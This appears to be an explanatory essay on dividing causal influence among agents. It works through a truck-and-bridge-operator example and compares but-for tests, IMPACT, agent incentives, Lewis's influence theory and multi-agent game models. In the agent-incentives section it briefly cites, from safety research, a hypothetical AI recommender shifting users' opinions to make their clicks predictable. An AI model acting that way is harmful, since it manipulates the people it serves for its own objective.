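# Attributing Influence When an Outcome Depends on Several Agents

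## The problem: one agent acts while another keeps the mechanism working

Causal attribution means working out which events or people brought about an outcome, and how much each contributed. Courts do it when they divide liability for an injury. Epidemiologists do it when a patient with lung cancer both smoked and worked with asbestos. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have built formal theories of it. Many of these start from the question of whether the outcome would have occurred without each possible cause, taken separately, which lawyers call the but-for test.

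Some outcomes need two agents in different roles. One acts, and the other must keep something working until the action is finished, as when a climber goes up a wall while a partner holds the rope. Asking the but-for question about each agent separately does not show how influence is divided between them. A very small example shows most of this difficulty.

### The bridge and its two variants

A driver wants to take a truck over a lift bridge. The span stays down only while an operator holds a lever, and the crossing takes three minutes. If the operator lets go during that time, the bridge opens and the truck backs off safely without crossing. The driver is the *acting agent*, whose single action starts the process leading to the outcome. The closed span is the *enabling mechanism*, without which the truck cannot cross. The operator is the *sustaining agent*, who must keep that mechanism working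 until the outcome occurs.

Five yes/no variables are enough to write this down. D is 1 if the driver drives and 0 if not. H1, H2 and H3 are 1 if the operator holds the lever in the first, second and third minute. Y is 1 if the truck reaches the far side:

Y = D × H1 × H2 × H3

A product of ones and zeros is 1 only when every factor is 1, so a single lapse by either agent stops the crossing. Multiplying yes/no variables is a common way to represent an outcome that requires several conditions at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame of a gas grill equals the gas level times the igniter, so there is no flame without both gas and a spark. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. He takes the minimum of the two variables, which equals their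 product when both are 0 or 1.

Two variants each change one feature. Both treat holding the lever as a single step, H. In the "two levers" case, a second operator has her own lever, G, and the span stays down if at least one operator holds. In the "responding operator" case, the only operator holds the lever only if the truck sets off.

| Case | Equations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Y = D × H1 × H2 × H3 | The driver drives, the operator holds for all three minutes, the truck crosses |
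| Two levers | Y = D × (H or G) | The driver drives, both operators hold, the truck crosses |
| Responding operator | H = D and Y = D × H | The driver drives, the operator responds by holding, the truck crosses |

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

Each row of the table is a small *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables and equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. Variables without an equation take their values from outside the model. Theorists call these variables exogenous, and call a full list of their values a context. In the basic case the context is D = H1 = H2 = H3 = 1, which determines Y. Halpern counts only variables with an equation in the model as possible causes. His convention therefore adds background variables for whatever moves the driver and the operator, with equations D = U1, H1 = U2 and so on. These additions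 don't change the values of the original variables.

Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. If a crane lifted the truck over the river, Y would be 1, but we couldn't infer from the equation that the driver had driven.

A model also takes some conditions for granted. The grill equations assume enough oxygen for a flame, and the bridge equations assume fuel in the tank and a road on the other side. Anything the modeller leaves out cannot be identified as a cause, and a sustaining agent is easy to leave out. Most drivers think of a bridge as simply being there, and a modeller who thought so too would write Y = D, which leaves out the operator. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a feature of his approach, because it moves the argument to whether one model represents the world better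 than another. That seems right for the bridge, where it is easy to explain why Y = D is a bad model.

Other choices are harder to settle. The basic case gives the operator three variables and the driver one, although the driver presumably also keeps a foot on the pedal for three minutes. Splitting D into D1, D2 and D3 would not change the circumstances in which the truck crosses, but it might change the result of a measure that counts variables instead of agents.

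An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's own equation with that value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the example of the responding operator, wedging the lever down replaces H = D with H = 1, and the driver can still go or stay. Taking the driver's keys instead sets D to 0 but leaves H = D in place, so the operator does not hold the lever either. Randomised trials try to achieve the same separation in practice by letting a coin flip, rather than income or education, decide who takes the drug.

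A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the form that matters most here, "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". It also reports that forty years of debate have cast doubt on every simple attempt to define causation this way. Computing a single counterfactual from a given model is much less controversial. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One infers the background conditions from what has been observed, then carries out the intervention, then computes the result.

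Suppose an inspector knows only that the truck crossed, and asks whether it would have crossed if the operator had let go in the second minute. In the basic case, the truck can cross only if all four variables are 1, so the inspector knows their values. Setting H2 to 0 gives 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the truck would not have crossed. With two levers, the crossing shows that the driver drove and that one or both operators held, but not which. Whether the truck would have crossed without the first operator depends on what the second one was doing, so the inspector has to find that out too.

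An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves its causes as they were, so setting H to 0 leaves D at 1, with a truck on its way and nobody at the lever. In everyday reasoning, someone might instead say of the responding operator, "If the operator hadn't been holding, that would have been because the truck never set off." This reasons backwards from the supposed change to its likely cause, which doesn't apply to interventions.

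### Policies and baselines

A *policy* is an agent's rule for what to do in each situation, while an action is what the agent did. H = D is the policy of holding the lever if the truck sets off and not otherwise. H = 1 on the day of the crossing is an action. The record of that day doesn't show which policy the operator followed. An operator who holds the lever all day out of habit and one who holds it only when a truck has set off would both leave the same entry, D = 1, H = 1, Y = 1. If the truck had stayed where it was, the first would still have held the lever and the second would not.

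Hammond and colleagues define these notions for games in general. A decision rule gives the probability of each option given what the agent can observe, and a policy is the set of all one agent's decision rules. The operator in the basic case makes three decisions and so needs three rules, for example to hold in the first minute if the truck sets off and in each later minute if it is still on the span. A rule can involve chance, as when an operator holds nine times out of ten. A decision can be changed in two ways. A hard intervention fixes the action itself, as the wedge fixes the lever. A soft intervention replaces the decision rule with another, as when a manager tells the operator to hold for every truck except those over the weight limit.

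A counterfactual about an agent needs a *baseline*, which is what we assume the agent does in the alternative case that we compare with reality. "Without the operator" could mean that the operator let go at the start, or in the third minute with the truck nearly over, or that the employer sent a substitute who held the lever instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the legal comparison as one with how the world would have been had the defendant not done what she did. We still have to specify what she would have done instead.

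One way to choose the baseline is by what is normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models, several philosophers have tried to build a distinction between default and deviant values into the definition of causation, though others have argued against doing so. In the bridge example, the normal value of H depends on facts that the equations don't contain. If holding the lever is the operator's job, letting go is abnormal, and a baseline of H = 0 compares the actual operator with a negligent one. If the span usually stands open for boats and the operator closed it as a favour, H = 0 is the normal case.

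Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, measure one agent's contribution by assuming that the other does whatever gives the best outcome. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. When the first brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second fails with probability 0.6. To work out what one vehicle contributed to a crash, they assume that the other brakes, since this makes a crash least likely. Even if both brake, a crash has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the most favourable alternative is still not safe. They minimise the probability of a crash because crashes are unwelcome, and suggest reversing the rule for outcomes that people want. In the truck example, whether the crossing is wanted depends on who is judging and what the truck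 is carrying.

The simplest baseline for the bridge sets an agent's variable to 0, so the driver stays put or the operator does not hold. Any other baseline needs to be stated alongside the figure it produces.

### Four questions about the same crossing

Someone who asks who got the truck across may want to know any of four things:

- whether an agent was a cause of the crossing at all;
- how large its part in the crossing was;
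- what it was able to bring about or prevent;
- whether it deserves blame, or credit.

Ordinary English uses "responsible" for all of these, and the technical literature is not much more consistent. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing causal responsibility from the duties of a role, liability to legal sanction, and moral responsibility. Wright and Puppe (2016), in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*, want lawyers to use "cause" only for the factual question, so that the word does not include judgments about who should answer for a harm.

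An actor either is a cause of an outcome or is not. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause of what happened, not the only cause or the most important one. This yes-or-no test leaves out differences that people care about. Halpern gives the example of an election won by eleven votes to none. Under the definition he uses, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six winning voters would be in a six-to-five win, yet a voter in the landslide seems to have mattered less.

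The size of an agent's part can mean either a grade that each agent receives separately or a share of a fixed total. Separate grades need not add up to any particular amount. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) uses shares. For a patient who smoked and worked with asbestos, it divides the total responsibility among smoking, asbestos, and background factors such as age and genes. For agents, the best-known way to compute shares is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join.

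Ability is what an agent could have done, whether or not it did it. On a day when no truck comes, the operator has the same power over the bridge as on any other day but has caused no crossing. Mu and Najib argue that ability bears on how to divide responsibility. Suppose both vehicles took the same gamble on not braking, but the second could have been certain of stopping. If they crash, Mu and Najib think it seems reasonable to hold the second more responsible, because it could have avoided the collision entirely. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on psychological theories of how people judge one another, also lists the practical capacity to prevent an outcome as a separate dimension, made up of means, skills and opportunity. Hart's "capacity-responsibility" refers instead to an agent's powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control.

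Blame also depends on what the agent knew, what it owed to others and what excuses it has. Suppose the truck is stolen, and the driver knows this but the operator has no way of knowing. The equations in the table don't change, but most people would judge the driver and the operator very differently. In American tort law, the strength of a defendant's causal connection to a harm and the defendant's degree of fault can likewise be separate factors when liability is divided among several causes.

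Researchers disagree about how blame relates to causation. Porter and colleagues treat being a cause as necessary for moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) allows for forms of responsibility that do not always involve causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. It also treats responsibility as weaker than blame and prior to it. The captain's responsibility looks more like a duty that comes with the role, so part of this disagreement may be over words.

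The first three questions are the subject here. Blame comes in only where researchers have defined a formal measure of it, and the word then has a technical meaning that involves no moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to bear, given its beliefs about the situation. Halpern illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks, and none of whom knows which he has. The man with the live bullets is the only cause of the prisoner's death, but if each man thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

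## What tests of one agent at a time measure and miss

### The but-for test and the difference measure

To run the but-for test on an agent, we set that agent's variable to 0, leave the others as they were, and see whether the outcome changes. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), a job discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly described the test as changing "one thing at a time". The Court added that the standard can be sweeping, because an event often has several but-for causes. Its example is a car accident that happens both because the defendant ran a red light and because of something the plaintiff did.

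The *difference measure* turns the answer into a number:

difference made by an agent = value of the outcome with the agent − value without the agent

In the basic case, setting D to 0 gives 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the driver scores 1 − 0 = 1. Setting the operator's three variables to 0 also stops the truck, so the operator scores 1. The same arithmetic for the other two cases gives this table.

| Case | Driver | First operator | Second operator | Sum |
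|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Two levers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Responding operator | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |

In the basic case, the scores add up to 2 for a single crossing, which is *double counting*. The problem gets worse if we score variables instead of agents. D, H1, H2 and H3 each score 1, for a total of 4, and splitting the driver's three minutes on the pedal into three variables would raise the total to 6.

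Epidemiologists have worked with sums like these for decades. In their sufficient-cause model, an outcome occurs when a complete set of component causes is present, and no component has an effect without the rest of its set. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) takes an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights in a home need bulbs, wires, a switch in the on position, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the lights stay off, so each is fully a cause of the light, and the system contains "500% causality". Wensink and colleagues see nothing wrong with this total. The five scores are fine as answers to separate yes-or-no questions, and the only mistake is to read them as shares of a whole.

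The two-lever case has the opposite fault, *zero counting*. If either operator lets go, the other still holds the span down, so each scores 0. Yet if both let go, the truck doesn't cross. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which more agents act than the outcome needs and no single one of them makes a difference. The scores happen to sum to 1 here because the driver gets all of the effect, so checking the total would not reveal that anything was missing.

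The same gap appears in health statistics. The excess fraction covers the cases that would not have occurred without an exposure, and the etiologic fraction covers the cases in which the exposure took part. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, points out that the two fractions differ when a person completes several sets of causes, each sufficient for the outcome. If both operators hold for a hundred crossings, the first operator's excess fraction is zero, no matter how much of the holding that operator did.

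The paper's framework assigns the outcome to whichever set was complete first. That would settle many medical cases, but not the bridge case. Each operator has to hold a lever until the truck is across, so both sets are complete at the same moment, no matter who took hold first.

### How the score depends on the other agent

So far every agent has done its part with certainty. Now suppose the single operator in the basic case holds the lever in each minute with probability 0.9, independently of the other minutes. The truck crosses with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if the driver sets off and 0 if the driver stays put, so the driver's average effect on the crossing is 0.729.

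If the operator holds the lever with probability 0.99 each minute, the driver's effect rises to about 0.970. If that probability is 0.5, the driver's effect falls to 0.125, even though nothing about the driver has changed. The operator's effect also depends on the driver. If the driver turns up on half of all days, holding the lever throughout raises the probability of a crossing by 0.5 compared with never holding it.

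An unreliable colleague lowers an agent's score when the agent needs that colleague, but raises it when the colleague is a substitute, as with two levers. Suppose the driver sets off, and the second operator holds with probability 0.9, again treating holding as one step. The first operator then raises the probability of a crossing from 0.9 to 1, an effect of 0.1. If the second operator holds only half the time, the first operator's effect rises to 0.5.

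Rothman and Greenland's *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005) includes among the main lessons of the sufficient-cause model that the strength of a component cause depends on how common its complementary causes are. *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a Columbia University teaching page adapted from Rothman's textbook, concludes that strength is therefore not a biological characteristic of the cause.

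The clearest illustration is phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and a certain amino acid in the diet. Wensink and colleagues explain that all human diets contain the amino acid, so on Earth genes account for all the variation in who gets the disease. They imagine another planet where everyone has the mutation but only some people eat the amino acid, so diet accounts for all the variation. The disease works the same way on both planets, and even on Earth doctors treat it by changing the patient's diet.

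A bridge whose operator never lets go is like Earth in this example. The bridge's records would show a crossing whenever a driver set off and none otherwise, so an analyst with only those records would have no reason to think the bridge had an operator.

Measures of what an agent could achieve, rather than what it did, also depend on the other agents. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a measure of a player's power in a team project. Under some assumptions, the same player scores highest when teammates always work to maximise that player's reward, and lowest when they always work to minimise it.

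### The odd-heads game and IMPACT

Averaging over what others do can also make an agent's effect disappear. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a LessWrong post by midco, describes a game in which two or more players each flip a fair coin, and everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. Suppose one player could choose a side instead of flipping. If the player chooses heads, the group wins when the others flip an even number of heads, which has probability 1/2. If the player chooses tails, the others need an odd number, which also has probability 1/2. So no player's choice alone changes the expected result, even though the coins together completely determine whether the group wins.

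The but-for test gives a very different answer once the coins have landed, because turning over any one coin would reverse the result. Every player therefore scores 1 in a winning round, so ten players score 10 in total. In a losing round, every player scores −1. Wins and losses are equally likely, so each player's average score is 0. An average effect of zero can thus mean that an agent never matters, or that it always matters but in a direction nobody could have predicted.

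Measuring one agent at a time avoids these problems when the agents' effects add up. In another of midco's games, the reward is the number of heads, so choosing heads instead of tails adds exactly one to the expected reward, whatever the other players do.

In a third game, a referee flips a coin, all the players shout the result, and everyone wins if it was heads. The coin determines both the shouts and the win, so forcing a player to shout "heads" would change neither the coin nor the result. A naive calculation would still make the shout look decisive, because the group wins whenever the player shouts "heads" and loses whenever the player shouts "tails".

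midco defines IMPACT so as to avoid this error. The definition uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and arrows in which the probabilities of each variable depend only on its direct causes. The IMPACT of a variable v on an outcome O is:

I(v) = E[O | v and the direct causes of v] − E[O | the direct causes of v]

E[O | …] is the expected value of O given the information after the bar. I(v) is therefore how much learning v changes the expected value of O for someone who already knows v's direct causes. In the referee game, anyone who knows how the coin landed already knows what the players will shout, so the shouts have an IMPACT of zero and the coin has all the IMPACT.

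I(v) varies from round to round, since it depends on what v turns out to be. midco takes its variance as the size of the IMPACT and proves that the sizes cannot add up to more than the variance of the outcome:

Var(I(v₁)) + … + Var(I(vₙ)) ≤ Var(O)

In the proof, someone learns the variables one at a time, causes before effects, and updates the expected outcome at each step. The updates add up to the gap between the first expectation and the actual outcome. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(O). I(v) is an average of the update v produces, based on less information, and averaging cannot increase variance. The two sides are equal when the variables form a single chain, each causing the next.

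This rules out double counting but can leave part of the variance unassigned, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the driver sets off on half of all days and the operator holds on half of all days, independently, with holding as a single step. The truck crosses with probability 1/4, so the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Learning that the driver has set off raises the expected value of Y from 1/4 to 1/2, and learning that the driver has stayed put lowers it to 0. The driver's IMPACT is therefore +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, and its variance is 1/16. The operator's is the same. Together they account for 2/16 of the 3/16, and the rest comes from the combination of their actions, which the measure assigns to neither of them. In the odd-heads game, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and every player's IMPACT is zero, so all of the variance comes from the combination.

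IMPACT also measures variation, so a driver who sets off every single day has none. That is the phenylketonuria problem again.

midco describes the results as unreviewed work. After a reader asked about the Shapley value, midco replied that IMPACT now seemed analogous to it and that one could probably rewrite the post in terms of Shapley values, though without being sure that the variance bound would carry over. The analogy can't be an identity if we compare Shapley values with these variances. Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, and the variances in the odd-heads game add up to zero.

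### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, start instead from an agent's goal and ask which parts of its surroundings the agent has reason to influence. They focus mainly on AI systems, such as a content recommender that might shift its users' opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict, but their definitions apply to any decision-maker with a goal.

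They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with a decision D, a utility U that the agent tries to maximise, and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, in a given situation, if the following holds for some decision d under every optimal policy:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

On the left, the decision d affects the world only through X, and everything X doesn't influence stays as it is under the optimal policy. In a later post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

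In the responding-operator case, H = D and Y = D × H. If the driver wants only to get across, the optimal choice is to drive, which gives Y = 1. If the truck still moves but the lever is as it would have been had the driver stayed put, then H = 0 and Y = 1 × 0 = 0. The two values of Y differ, so the driver has an instrumental control incentive on the lever. In the basic case, the operator holds the lever whether or not the driver drives, so the driver's decision doesn't affect the lever and the driver has no such incentive.

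Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one model with a given diagram contains such an incentive if and only if the diagram has a directed path from D through X to U. A particular model with that path may still lack the incentive. If we add a second operator who always holds a second lever, the path from the driver through the first lever to the crossing remains, but the first lever no longer makes any difference, so the incentive is gone. Overdetermination hides influence here, as it did in the but-for test.

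An agent may also have reason to want control it doesn't have. In the basic case with an unreliable operator, a driver able to fix the lever could raise the probability of crossing from 0.729 to 1. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control. It requires no path from the decision to the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to cause it.

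The calculation for the responding operator treated H = D as just an equation, so an electric relay that lowered the span whenever a truck set off would have produced the same result. This follows from the method, in which every variable except the decision has an equation from the start and the agent's policy supplies the missing one. If the operator's equation were missing too, the driver would have no expected utility to maximise.

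Suppose that the driver gains 1 by crossing and loses 0.8 by setting out. If the operator holds with probability 0.9 a minute, driving is worth 0.729 − 0.8 = −0.071, and the driver should stay at home. If the probability is 0.99, driving is worth about 0.17, and the driver should go. The driver has no optimal policy until we specify what the operator does, so an analysis with a single decision has to treat the operator as a fixed part of the environment.

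Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the single-decision test isn't always appropriate, because other agents may change their policies. For example, an adversary who learns that someone has gained better information may become more cautious, which can leave that person worse off than before. Everitt and colleagues consider the test safe when nothing else adapts to the change under study. Even then, it gives only a yes or no answer. *Agent Incentives* offers no way to compare the strength of two incentives, and the later post leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

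### Lewis on influence

The philosopher David Lewis offered an account in which influence comes in degrees. His original 1973 theory defined causation in terms of simple counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later revised it fairly radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption, where one potential cause brings about an outcome that another would otherwise have caused.

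In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) considers Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw scores 0 on the but-for test. But if Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

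Lewis generalises from this to influence, where how, when and whether the effect occurs depend on how, when and whether the cause does. An alteration of an event is the event as it happened, a slightly different version of it, or something else in its place, including nothing at all. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first, not too far from what actually happened, would have led to corresponding alterations of the second, at least some of them different from one another.

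Lewis says that influence comes in degrees "in a rough and multidimensional way", depending on how many alterations of the cause make a difference, how far they are from reality, and how much the effects differ. He gives no formula for combining these. He also needs degrees because a distant planet's gravity very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. He says we can usually neglect such tiny effects, and that Suzy's throw normally makes a much bigger difference than either the planet or Billy.

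To apply this to the bridge, we need to describe the crossing in more detail than Y = 1. Suppose the operator holds the lever all morning. A driver who leaves ten minutes later arrives ten minutes later, and one who takes a different lane or a heavier truck crosses differently. The operator could switch hands or grip the lever more tightly, but only letting go would change the crossing. The driver influences whether, when and how the truck crosses, and the operator influences only whether it crosses.

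Lewis's account would therefore probably rank the driver above the operator. That is a reasonable ranking of who shaped the details of the crossing, but it doesn't help someone who cares only whether the truck got across. Like the earlier scores, the ranking also depends on what the operator does. If the operator holds for exactly the three minutes that the truck needs, a driver who leaves ten minutes late doesn't cross at all.

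This account also fails in the two-lever case. Changing what one operator does while the other holds makes no difference to the crossing, so on this account neither has any influence on it. Lewis deliberately sets such symmetrical cases aside as poor tests of a theory, because he thinks it unclear whether to call each of the two a cause or neither. If neither is a cause, the combination could still be one. Setting these cases aside may be fair for a theory of the word "cause", but it leaves out the case that someone dividing influence between two operators needs to solve.

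Preemption can also remove influence completely, as in a story that Lewis takes from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain and is ready to take control if he is about to do anything else. He does what she wants of his own accord, so she does nothing. Jones would have behaved the same way whatever his initial brain state, so that state has no influence on his behaviour. Lewis still counts it as a cause, because he defines causation as a chain of steps with influence at each step. Here the chain runs through the state of Jones's brain after the neuroscientist has read it.

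Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, uses such cases against the theory. Goh (2020) discusses another objection, from Michael Strevens, in which Sylvie and Bruno each fire a ball towards a jar and the balls collide. If Sylvie had fired a millisecond earlier, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar in the same way. Her shot therefore has no substantial direct influence on the shattering, though intuitively it is one of the causes. Strevens argues that no chain of influence connects her shot to the shattering either, but Sungho Choi disputes this.

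### Ranking, shares and control

A driver's score of 1 shows that the crossing depended on the driver, given that the operator was holding the lever. This can help someone work out, for instance, whether stopping the driver with a phone call would have prevented the crossing. It doesn't measure whether the driver mattered more than the operator. Wensink and colleagues deny that there is a "most causative cause". They argue that when a predator kills its prey, the death required both animals, and neither was more of a cause than the other. The difference between an average effect of 0.729 for one agent and 0.5 for another may reflect only how often each one's partner turns up.

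Dividing each score by the total converts the scores to shares, but it can't restore a contribution that the test has scored as zero. In the basic case, the driver and the operator get half each, which seems acceptable. With two levers, the driver gets everything and the operators get nothing, although the truck could not have crossed without at least one operator.

An agent's score is also separate from its control over the outcome. In the basic case, both agents score 1 because either could have stopped the truck, but neither could have got it across alone. With two levers, neither operator could have stopped the truck alone, so 0 is the correct score for that ability, though it is a poor measure of what the two operators contributed to the crossing.

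## How the second agent's response changes the measured influence

### Freezing the lever or letting the operator respond

Suppose the truck has crossed and we want to know what difference the drive made. We set D to 0 and recompute Y, but first we have to decide what the operator does in this imagined case. We can either hold the operator's action fixed, so that the lever stays where it was, or let the operator's policy determine the action again.

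In the basic case the choice makes no difference, because the operator holds the lever either way. In the responding-operator case, where H = D and Y = D × H, we can calculate three effects.

| What we change | D | H | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual crossing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Cancel the drive, let the operator respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cancel the drive, freeze the lever down | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
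| Keep the drive, give the operator the response to no drive | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Cancelling the drive and letting the operator respond gives the *total effect*. Freezing the lever isolates the part of the effect that bypasses the operator, and keeping the drive isolates the part that runs only through the operator. These two partial effects add up to −2, twice the total effect of −1. The crossing needs both the truck and the lever, so removing either one prevents it, and each partial effect counts the whole loss. If Y were D + H instead, each partial effect would be −1 and the total would be −2, so the partial effects would add up to the total.

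In other cases, the measured influence depends on whether we freeze the second agent's action or let that agent respond. Suppose a standby operator watches the first operator and takes hold of a second lever only if the first operator lets go. Then G = 1 − H and Y = D × (H or G). In the actual case, the first operator holds and the standby does nothing. If we make the first operator let go and allow the standby to respond, the truck still crosses, so the first operator's effect is 0. If we make the first operator let go but freeze G at 0, the truck doesn't cross, so the effect is −1.

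Both numbers are correct. A manager who wants to know whether the station could spare the first operator needs the 0, but that number would mislead someone asking whose work kept the span down that day.

### Policies that respond to other policies

So far the responding operator's rule, H = D, has stayed the same. Over a longer period the rule may change, for example if the operator learns that trucks now come only once a week and stops using the lever. The single-decision analysis of incentives can't represent such a change.

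Hammond and colleagues represent the second agent's response by adding *mechanism variables* to a game. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent in the diagram. For a decision, this parent is the agent's decision rule, and for any other variable it is the set of parameters that fix its probabilities. Arrows into a decision rule come from the other rules and parameters that the agent considers when choosing it. A *rationality relation* specifies how the agent chooses, for instance by picking a rule that maximises its expected utility given the other agents' rules.

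These arrows can form a loop, since the driver's best rule may depend on the operator's and vice versa. A loop can have several solutions, or none. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one value for each solution.

In the bridge example, suppose the operator can't see the road and has to decide whether to hold before knowing if a truck is coming. The operator gains 1 from a crossing and loses 0.3 by holding, again treated as a single step. The driver gains 1 by crossing and loses 0.8 by setting out, as before. Neither can do better by changing alone if the driver always sets out and the operator always holds, or if the driver always stays home and the operator never holds. In a third solution both act at random, the driver setting out with probability 0.3 and the operator holding with probability 0.8. The probability of a crossing is therefore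 1, 0 or 0.24, depending on the solution.

Suppose that, in the solution where both always do their part, the truck's owner orders the driver to set out on only one day in five. If the operator doesn't hear of the order, the operator keeps holding and the average number of crossings per day falls from 1 to 0.2. If the operator does hear of it, holding is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the operator stops and crossings fall to 0. The order's effect is therefore −0.8 if the operator's policy can't adapt and −1 if it can.

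Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *post-policy* if the agents have already settled on their rules and *pre-policy* if they can choose their rules knowing about it. They note that the distinction depends on what the agents know, not on who moves first. In their example, a worker who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees this choice but not the worker's temperament decides whether to hire. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps its hiring rule, and the worker's expected utility is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If a publicly known lottery decides who goes, the firm can no longer infer temperament from a degree. Its best rule is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected utility of 4.25.

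Hammond and colleagues also model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected the ban to make customers better off on average. In the model, the two insurers originally charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After the ban, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, and the average customer is about £29 worse off. More than a quarter of customers never switch insurer, so the firms do better by charging them a high price than by competing for the rest. The researchers stress that the model is highly simplified, so it is weak evidence about real insurance, but it shows how agents' responses to a change can reverse its expected effect.

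As of 2023, extending the single-decision definitions of incentives to several agents was left to future work. It requires deciding, among other things, whether an incentive has to exist in every equilibrium or only in some. The same question arises for influence. In the game with the unsighted operator, the driver's choice makes a difference of 1 to the crossing in the equilibrium where the operator always holds, and of 0 in the one where the operator never does.

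### The bodyguard and the assassin

Whether the second agent's action is held fixed or allowed to respond also affects who counts as a cause. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who suspects that someone will try to poison a victim at dinner. He can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine, but it works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. An assassin watches him and then poisons the other drink. One evening the bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin chooses the wine, and the victim dies.

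If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died. The bodyguard's choice therefore fails the but-for test. It does count as a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. With the poison fixed in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine saves the victim.

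Triantafyllou and his co-authors find this verdict counter-intuitive because the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died. A defender of the definition can reply that the poison was in the wine, and that only what actually happened should matter. The researchers answer that the assassin put it there only because the antidote was in the water. Freezing the assassin's action keeps it in place after removing the reason for it. I think they are right if the question is about control, though the defender's reply has some force if the question is only which events combined to kill the victim.

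Another way to fix the definition is to exclude abnormal scenarios. Given the assassin's policy, it would be abnormal for the antidote and the poison to end up in the same drink. But excluding every abnormal scenario leaves the death with no cause, and the poisoning surely was one.

Letting everyone respond also leads to odd results. In a companion story, an assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water, and his policy is to do so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If we cancel the first poisoning, he uses the second chance, so the first poisoning alone is not a but-for cause. When we apply the but-for test to sets of actions, the cause is the first poisoning together with the failure to poison at the second chance. It is strange to count not poisoning somebody as part of the cause of their death.

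Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two conditions to deal with these stories. Both refer to a *witness*, the imagined scenario used to show that the outcome need not have happened.

*Counterfactual Eligibility* allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that moment in the witness scenario. At his second chance, the assassin actually faced poisoned water but would have faced clean water in the witness scenario, so his doing nothing can't be part of the cause.

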